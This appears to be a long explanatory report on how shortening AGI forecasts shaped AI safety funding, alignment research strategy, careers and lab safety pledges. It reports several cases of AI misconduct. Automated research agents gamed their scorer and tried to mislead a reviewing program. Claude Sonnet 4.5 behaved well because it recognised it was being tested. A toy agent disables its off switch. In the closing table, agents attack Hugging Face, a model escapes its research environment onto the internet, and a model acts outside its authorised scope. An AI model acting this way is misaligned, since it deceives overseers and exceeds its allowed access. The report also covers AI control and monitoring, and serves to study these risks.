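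Critics also see a conflict of interest. If a researcher with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation published a finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion, about five times what it may give to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that it will own outright. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* quotes Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University, who points out that the company will make the decisions and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying.

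Coefficient's ties to Anthropic are more personal. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Redwood, which Coefficient supports, investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though OpenAI brought Redwood in, which suggests that it didn't consider the group hostile. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", and Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Still, with few donors unconnected to AI companies, the field has fewer people willing to pay for research that would damage all of those companies.

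If AGI takes much longer than donors expect, rapid giving could also leave the field without reserves. If Coefficient spent about $1 billion a year on AI safety plus the average annual commitment to GiveWell, it would draw about $2.5 billion a year from the couple's $21 billion. At a 7% return, the money would last about 13 years. That is well past a median AGI forecast of 2031 but short of one of 2045, unless new donors arrive. The couple want to spend their fortune within their lifetimes anyway, and the critic of the AGI bet doesn't expect funding to disappear even if there is a crash.

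The organisations that receive the money could run into trouble much sooner. A group that triples its staff on a two- or three-year grant has to raise the same sum again when the grant ends, possibly just after AI shares have fallen. After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund still needed another $450,000 a month in September 2023, when forecast dates for AGI were the earliest they had ever been.

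## How technical alignment research moved towards near-term empirical work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. When AGI seemed distant, much of this research was mathematical work on systems nobody knew how to build. As AGI timelines shortened, many researchers turned to experiments on existing models, which can produce usable results within months.

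The best-known organisation taking the mathematical approach was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the study of how an idealised agent should reason, make choices and accept correction, whatever technology it runs on.

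An off switch is one example of the problem. If an agent expects a score of 10 for continuing to work and 0 for being switched off, it gains by disabling the switch. If its designers raise the score for shutdown to 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. If they set both scores to 10, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new AI it designs. A good theory would describe an agent that wants to stay correctable, even when it is far more capable than people, but nobody could say how long finding such a theory would take.

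MIRI first moved away from this agenda for reasons other than shorter AGI timelines. In 2017, well before most forecasters shortened their timelines, it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. By December 2020, its leaders had concluded that this research had "largely failed" too.

### What unfinished research is worth

The argument against long projects is that work left unfinished when AGI arrives is worth little unless AI can finish it. By the earlier formula, a theory that needs 20 more years has a 48% chance of being finished before AGI if the median forecast is 2045, but only 6% if it is 2031. To justify the same effort as a two-year experiment, the theory, if finished in time, would have to be about twice as valuable as the experiment under the 2045 median and 12 times as valuable under the 2031 median.

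An unfinished theory keeps some of its value if AI can complete it, but starting early saves little time if AI can do the whole job quickly. In that case, the most valuable human research is the work that must be done before people can safely hand the rest to AI.

### Plans for a near date

In 2022 Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky proposed planning as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world otherwise like the present one. He imagined a company that expected to build it within about a year, using methods like those already in use, and that could delay by six to 24 months for safety. He assumed the early date for planning, but thought transformative AI might be decades away and expected the real transition to be less abrupt than in his scenario.

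He chose the scenario partly because it was the easiest to picture in detail. An early arrival would also leave the least time to react, so thinking about it in advance would help most. Planners who repeated the exercise every few years could learn from how their answers changed. He doubted they would learn as much by refining a best guess about a world 30 years away. The assumption leaves out safety methods that would take a decade to invent.

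MIRI also expected AGI fairly soon. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, arriving in about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years because one researcher said 52. But rather than turning to quicker research, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

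MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The hope came from the public response to ChatGPT and to warnings about extinction, so the expected date of AGI was only part of the explanation. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. A MIRI staff member wrote in a forum thread started by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

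Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a note to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. She expected technical evidence, ideally from experiments, to do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asked what an AI company should do if it believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought there was about an even chance that by 2027 AI would be able to replace a top researcher at such a company. He argued that even people with longer timelines should put the chance above 10%, which was high enough to require a plan.

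Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment. His first priority was to keep models reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real causes of what they do, so that monitors could spot bad intentions. He also wanted better tests, tighter security and more work on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. He put fundamental work on understanding models and supervising very capable ones in a second tier. He wanted that work to continue, but thought it was too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first.

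Readers objected that this plan left out governments, which might act suddenly if the danger became obvious. The plan also did little about rivals. DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, so one company's careful alignment work might give the world only about two extra months.

### Methods that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind's plan allows for a slightly later date and a wider range of research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave for future work the new risks that superintelligence might bring.

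Because there may be little time, Shah and colleagues want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put the safeguards in place quickly whenever it needed them. This favours methods that fit how companies already build models, such as extra training and monitors for harmful behaviour. They accept that these methods are rougher than ones with general theoretical guarantees, which may not be ready in time.

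Suppose a quick method takes one year to develop and prevents 40% of the expected harm from AGI, while a theory takes ten years and prevents 90%. Neither helps if AGI arrives before it is ready, so the quick method is the better choice if AGI arrives after the first year but before the tenth.

| Average share of harm prevented | 2045 median | 2031 median |
|---|---|---|
| Quick method | 39% | 35% |
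| Ten-year theory | 62% | 23% |

The two methods are equally good when the median forecast for AGI is nearly eight years away, or around 2034. The quick method's value hardly depends on when AGI arrives, which is the main attraction of an anytime approach for people unsure about timelines. But a group that uses only quick methods loses a lot of value if AGI comes late.

Samuel Albanie, a co-author of DeepMind's AGI safety plan, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the team keeps some diversity in its research because timelines are uncertain, although some of that work would make little sense if progress sped up sharply. The plan covers about the next five years, partly because the team can reasonably estimate computing power and research effort over that period. The team expects to revise the plan along the way.

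### Interpretability without full understanding

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a trained model. The most ambitious of them hoped to reverse-engineer a whole network, as a programmer might recover source code from finished software. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* on 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind no longer had this goal.

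In the new approach, set out in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers start from a problem that matters for AGI going well. They then look for a "proxy task", a version of the problem that they can measure on a current model, and try the simplest methods first. A project driven by curiosity gets a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which the researchers have to find a proxy task or move on.

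In the team's main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and behaved well for that reason. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had made the test useful again while understanding only a little of what was happening inside the model.

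This example also counted against the team's earlier research. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features in the hope that people can interpret each one. Despite years of effort across the field, sparse autoencoders suppressed test awareness no better than the simple subtraction did. The team had also predicted that detectors built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

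AGI timelines influenced the change but probably didn't decide it. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks feedback makes research progress faster. Its other reasons for the change were disappointing results and the more interesting behaviour of newer models. These might have been enough even if forecasts hadn't changed.

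*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this approach for rewarding measurable results over understanding. Researchers compare interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with simpler ones, and work continues only if it scores better on the chosen measure. The DeepMind team recognises part of this danger, noting that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score very well and still miss strategic deception. It recommends that researchers keep asking how their proxy measure might mislead them. That helps against a bad proxy, but it doesn't protect a method that needs ten years of development before it outperforms the alternatives.

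### Handing alignment research to AI

Hobbhahn hoped that the first AI able to replace top researchers would do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. At that speed, five years of human work done beforehand would save the AI at most 18 days. But if the company allowed only three months, the AI would do about 25 years' worth, and the earlier human work would add a fifth to that. The value of the earlier work therefore depends on how long developers are willing to wait once they have such an AI. Shah and colleagues expect AI to take on more safety work if research accelerates, because people would have very little time to notice and fix new problems.

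Anthropic began testing automated alignment research in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that other agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic is pursuing this work because models already help to build their successors and alignment has to keep up.

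The largest test came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination and power seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and tested it by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

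The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test (for three tests, the cube root of their product). Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the results on two tests and neglecting the third. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

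Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, though under very different conditions.

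| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to 8 hours for each idea | up to 48 hours, five agents at once |
| Attempts | 30 ideas across seven failures | about 150 scored methods for one failure |
| Chance to improve after a result | none | after every attempt |
| Cost per hour | $150 each | about $4 each in model fees |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas. They also note that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about five points better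 than it was.

Anthropic gives a more flattering comparison in its public summary, where it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of six human proposals, while the 85% comes from the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

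The agents didn't seem to need people to choose a direction for them. They did about as well in 30 further runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs without one. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every run began with a review of published human research. They suggest that people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

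A smaller experiment came closer to what plans based on short timelines need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had trained it to score well on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work can replace Anthropic's full alignment training.

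The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating attempts but warn that a future agent might try harder to hide what it was doing. If people rely on an AI because they don't have time to do the research themselves, they will also have little time to check its work.

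### Whether today's results will carry over

The most serious objection to near-term experiments is that future models may behave differently from the ones researchers can study now. Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one example of a method failing between one model and the next. In another, Anthropic investigated real cybersecurity incidents involving its models and concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it could design them only after the incidents.

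Shah and colleagues reply that capabilities should improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow. If so, a problem should first appear in a mild form, and researchers can learn which of their assumptions are wrong before the stakes become extreme. But progress that is smooth relative to those inputs could still be fast in calendar time. If AI made research ten times faster, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Filan raised this difficulty with Albanie, since researchers who learn by testing each model need time to run the tests.

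Using AI for safety research would help only if it sped up safety research as much as other AI research. Chen and colleagues suspect it might not. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only when an AI works alone for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

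### Crowding and the case for long projects

If researchers all plan for the same few years, they may converge on a small set of ideas. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* described the big AI companies as relying almost entirely on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, and noted that this approach fails if capabilities jump suddenly. The August agents also converged, using one basic technique in 98% of their methods for sycophancy and another in 95% of their methods for power seeking.

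Staff numbers give only a rough idea of how crowded the field is. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that full-time technical staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, helped by the larger grants described earlier. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability, or 5–10% of the 600. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on whether AI can work autonomously and 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation. The figures for individual agendas cover only one year, so they can't show whether older agendas shrank. Because the field doubled, an agenda could have kept all its staff while its share of the field fell substantially.

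A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and argued that slow progress by a few like-minded people was weak evidence that the problem was too hard to solve in time.

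The same reader pointed out that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly. This changes the earlier arithmetic, which assumes that a theory takes exactly 20 years.

 A theory might instead have the same chance of success every year. The chance that it arrives before AGI is then

*m* / (*m* + *n*)

where *m* is the median number of years until AGI and *n* is the median number of years until the breakthrough. If *n* is 20 and AGI has a 2031 median, so that *m* is 5, the chance is 20%, compared with 6% for a project that takes exactly 20 years. If twice as many people worked on independent approaches, *n* would fall to 10 and the chance would rise to 33%.

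The formula also helps explain MIRI's decision. An international halt that moved the median for AGI from five years away to 20 would raise the chance from 20% to 50%, a larger increase than doubling the number of researchers would produce. MIRI's leaders doubted that technical work would succeed in time unless policy delayed AGI. Someone who thought a halt was very unlikely would expect more benefit from adding researchers or using quick methods.

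Supporters of near-term work don't generally want long projects to stop. The DeepMind interpretability team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and claims only that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more with a pragmatic approach. That is compatible with having a few people work on theories that would be useful if AGI came in the 2040s.

It is less clear that people can leave those theories for AI to finish. The August agents succeeded on problems where a test could show whether a method worked, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite an argument that automating this kind of research is the most dangerous, because flawed human judgement would let an AI's errors pass unnoticed. Work on a theory of agency is hard to supervise in this way. Before using an AI's theory,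 someone would have to judge whether it was sound, and the people best placed to do that have spent years working on such theories themselves.

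## How people changed their studies, jobs and savings

People also use AGI timelines to decide what to study and where to work. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their jobs, decided to put its new effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. It gave its reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people had limited time to influence AGI before governments settled the laws, and that it could help more people influence it.

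80,000 Hours had already ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and shorter timelines led it to spend less effort on everything else. It said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and would probably publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Its job board would list fewer jobs outside AI. It kept its old articles online and still planned to cover subjects, such as biosecurity, where AI makes the danger worse. The change affected its podcast more than its one-to-one advice, which already favoured people interested in AI.

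When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced this on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic regretted losing a trusted adviser that covered many causes, and wanted the AGI work to have a separate name. The critic also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, experts on nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours might still start a second website, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. The critic accepted that 80,000 Hours had never been neutral between causes. Before 2025, though, people who doubted its views on AI could still get up-to-date advice from it.

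Another reader asked 80,000 Hours to promise in advance to reverse the change if its forecast failed, for example if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, but it named none and set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. An investment condition would not have been met so far, because spending has kept rising. A condition based on the forecast itself is harder to write, because even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, that wouldn't show that its arrival by then had been implausible.

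### A doctorate or a job

Advisers disagree about whether someone who wants to work on AI safety should spend five or six years on a doctorate first. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an 80,000 Hours adviser, calculates how much more effective a doctorate would have to make someone to justify the delay. It uses a Metaculus forecast with a median of July 2027, which gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9%, the chance that AGI would still be in the future after six years was 41/91, or 45%. If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay is worthwhile only if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective.

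That calculation understates the value of a doctorate because it includes only the chance of finishing before AGI arrives. The same forecast gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050, which would leave the graduate decades to use the training. Over a 40-year career, a six-year delay would cut the expected working years before AGI by roughly 40%, rather than 55%.

The table does the same for a five-year doctorate started at the end of 2026. It again assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, a 40-year career and no value in work done after AGI.

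| | 2031 median | 2045 median |
|---|---|---|
| Expected useful years, starting work now | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| Expected useful years after a doctorate | 3.6 | 16.5 |
| How much better the doctorate must make later work | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| The same, if research during the doctorate is worth half as much as a job | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| The same, if a year's work now is worth 15% more than a year's work next year | 4.0 times | 2.4 times |

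If a doctorate makes each later year of work 1.5 times as valuable and the research done during it has no value, doing the doctorate and skipping it are equally good when the median forecast puts AGI about nine years away.

The spread of possible AGI dates can matter as much as the median. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 9 or 27 years. Someone who starts work now gets 13 useful years on average. Someone who does the five-year doctorate first gets 0, 4 or 22, which averages 8.7. If the doctorate makes each of those years count 1.5 times, the two choices are equal. But a student who treated the nine-year median as a fixed date would compare 9 with 4 × 1.5 = 6 and take the job. If the latest date were 40 years away instead of 27, the median would be the same but the doctorate would be the better choice.

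The fourth row matters because doctoral students often do useful research. *Whether you should do a PhD* describes a doctorate as closer to an entry-level research job than to more school, though American students often spend a year or two on classes. One commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate could be worthwhile even if it halved the time someone had left for research, provided it made that research three times better. In the table, a threefold improvement is enough under either median, unless early work is worth much more than later work.

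The last row comes from an objection to the 2023 calculation. If the AI safety field grows by 10–20% a year, each person's work adds less as others arrive, so a year of work now is worth more than one later. The adviser replied that a doctorate replaces someone's least productive years instead of delaying the whole career. Just before AGI arrives, people will also know better what it looks like, which makes late work more useful. Short timelines have another disadvantage for students, because they are most plausible if today's methods lead to AGI, and the newest models are harder to study at a university than in a company.

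*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that a doctorate commits people for three to seven years. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that students can leave if timelines shorten, though this may upset their supervisors. Leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, but a student might have no reason to leave until AGI arrives, which would be too late. Someone who took a job instead could still apply for a doctorate after learning that AGI was decades away.

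The 2023 adviser thought a person's fit for a doctorate matters more than timelines, which is probably right for most people. If the median AGI date moves from 2045 to 2031, the improvement needed to justify a doctorate rises from 1.3 times to 2.0 times, but the actual improvement could easily be anywhere from nothing to threefold.

### How many people moved into AI safety

The 2025 count found about 600 full-time technical staff in AI safety and about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The person who made the count had earlier estimated about 100 non-technical staff in 2022. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years and the field as a whole nearly tripled. The count was made by listing organisations and estimating their staff from their websites, which leaves a lot of room for error. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, once with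 10 people and once with 40. A Berkeley centre was listed with 10 staff, but a researcher there counted about 18. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought only about a quarter worked on AI safety. The list also misses researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way.

Training programmes keep better records. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts only completed applications. The numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

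| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 100 |

Applications for the MATS summer programme rose 23% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Shorter timelines may have contributed, but the increase may also reflect programmes becoming better known, more jobs for people who complete them, and better terms. MATS now offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing power. It also centralised its review of applications in 2026, which may have changed how many people completed an application.

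About 5% of the summer 2026 applicants got an offer. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, usually accepts about 3%. An April 2026 survey of hiring in the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical fellowships that year, about twice the field's entire staff in 2025. Yet organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can work without supervision and train others. A doctorate is one way to become that kind of researcher, so some people have a reason to do one even on fairly short timelines.

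MATS's applicant records also provide a rough check on claims that students are leaving university because of AGI. The share of applicants still enrolled on a course stayed within a fairly narrow band, and it would probably have fallen if large numbers were dropping out. The check misses students who left for a company or a start-up, and a student who leaves for a well-paid AI job may not be thinking about AGI at all. The share of applicants with doctorates seems to have changed more, rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then falling to 8% in summer 2026. But that cohort's education categories add up to only 75%, compared with about 98% or more before, so MATS may have recorded education differently.

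### Leaving a laboratory, or staying

Short timelines can draw people who want to influence AGI to AI companies, but can also make it harder for them to stay with a clear conscience. In *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, Nolan (2025) reports that Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years at the company. He called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" and said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He thought even a responsible laboratory had to hurry because others could cut corners.

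Adler's reasons involve speed, but others left for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, both left in 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. That disagreement could have led him to resign whether he expected AGI in 2027 or 2050. Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence, which also aims to build superintelligence.

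Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. A former employee's estimate is weak evidence, and it would be more useful if it could be compared with turnover in OpenAI's other teams. Many worried employees also stay. By July 2026, more than 1,350 people working at leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for international work on managing the speed of AI development.

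A race to AGI also raises what a company can afford to pay its researchers. If winning were worth $1 trillion, hiring someone who raised the chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. But high pay gives companies a reason to automate the work. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completes METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. A company could therefore let a model work about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. Researchers who expect to be replaced within a few years have another reason to take a well-paid job now rather than do a doctorate.

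### Saving for a future that may not come

Adler also wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for his retirement savings or a future family to matter. He didn't say that he had stopped saving or decided against children, so his remark isn't evidence that he changed his behaviour.

The case for saving less because of short timelines is weaker than it looks. If there is an even chance that AGI would make savings worthless, because everyone was either dead or rich, a dollar that a 30-year-old saves for age 65 keeps about 50% of its expected value under the 2031 median and 64% under the 2045 median. Over 35 years, what AGI does matters much more than when it arrives. If AGI replaced most workers and the income went to owners of capital, as in Maresca's model, a young person with short timelines should save more.

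In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash years later once companies have fully adopted the technology. Workers could then do most of their saving while wages were high. If AI never automated the last 1% of tasks, wages could keep rising indefinitely.

Todd thinks people overreact when they choose a trade to escape automation. He argues that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because consultants earn much more now and plumbers' wages could take a long time to catch up. He favours office work that depends on social skills, management or judgement in unclear situations. But he thinks a physical trade makes more sense than it used to for students who were already undecided about university.

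### When AGI seemed to move further away

In early 2025, new models that reasoned step by step convinced many people that AGI was close. Opinion shifted toward later dates in the second half of the year because the models' skill at mathematics and coding hadn't carried over well to everyday tasks. Over the year, the median forecast for Metaculus's stricter AGI question moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to Wiblin (2026) in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

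After January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" in the explanation of its strategy, but did not change the strategy itself. In a footnote, it says it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Applications to MATS's summer 2026 programme closed on 18 January and reached a record high. Some applicants may have been responding to the new coding agents that impressed programmers in December. Still, there is little sign in either case that people gave up on AI safety when forecasts moved later.

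A two-year delay shouldn't change many careers. In the doctorate calculation, moving the median from 2031 to 2033 lowers the required improvement from 2.0 times to 1.7 times. That could decide a close choice, but it wouldn't justify starting a new career. Anyone who did so would soon have faced another reversal. Wiblin called his January episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July his own timeline had shortened by about a year, though he still thought AGI might not come until the mid-2030s.

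Todd advises people to plan for a range of timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and not everyone has to focus on the shortest. A senior official with influence now can contribute most if AGI comes soon, while a new graduate may do more good by building skills for a later date. One reply to the 2023 doctorate post suggested that the AI safety community as a whole should focus more on short timelines, because it can have more influence if AGI comes soon. If it thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely, it might put about 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others.

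Planning too heavily around early dates also has drawbacks. One campaigner for a pause in AI development has seen people abandon projects whose impact would have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. Such a project can still do some good in 2027, and it keeps its full value if AGI arrives later than the median forecast.

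## Company safety pledges, training pauses and calls to slow down

An AI company that expects AGI soon may speed up or slow down. In 2025 most of the visible evidence showed companies speeding up. In 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both delayed training and called for limits on the whole industry, though only sometimes because of an AGI forecast.

### A promise to stop, and the exception to it

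In 2023 AI companies began publishing promises to pause training under certain conditions. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy named abilities the company considered dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, and committed it to testing its models for them. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model developed one of these abilities before adequate safeguards were in place, and to resume only once they were.

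OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it.

People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in 2060 can make the same safety pledge if it takes effect when a model reaches a set threshold, whenever that happens. Such a pledge is easy to make while the threshold seems decades away, but once it seems a year away, the company has to consider that it may soon have to stop while a rival carries on.

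In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this exception is that pausing without such a lead would not protect the public, because a rival would build the dangerous model anyway. Suppose a company needs six months to finish its safeguards. If it is nine months ahead, it can pause for six and still build the model first, with safeguards in place. If it is one month ahead, a rival would build the model five months before the safeguards are ready, and the company would have lost its lead.

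The exception also cancels the promise when people with short timelines would most want it kept. If four companies are within a month of each other and all have the same exception, none pauses, even if each would gladly stop if the others did.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to assess some models from months to days, under pressure from competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is a fair answer for tests that consist of thousands of standard questions, but a weaker one for finding new kinds of misuse, which depends on people having time to think of them. Ordinary competition for customers could explain the shorter testing, whatever OpenAI's managers believed about AGI.

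OpenAI was still willing to delay a release in some cases. In July 2025 it postponed its open model indefinitely for more safety checks, as Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the company couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released the model the following month.

### Forecasts and accidents as reasons to slow down

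The table lists the main steps of 2026 with the reasons that people gave for them.

| Date | Step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Staff at leading AI companies sign the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | The speed of AI development |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking |
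| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A model got onto the internet from a research environment |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | More time for security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

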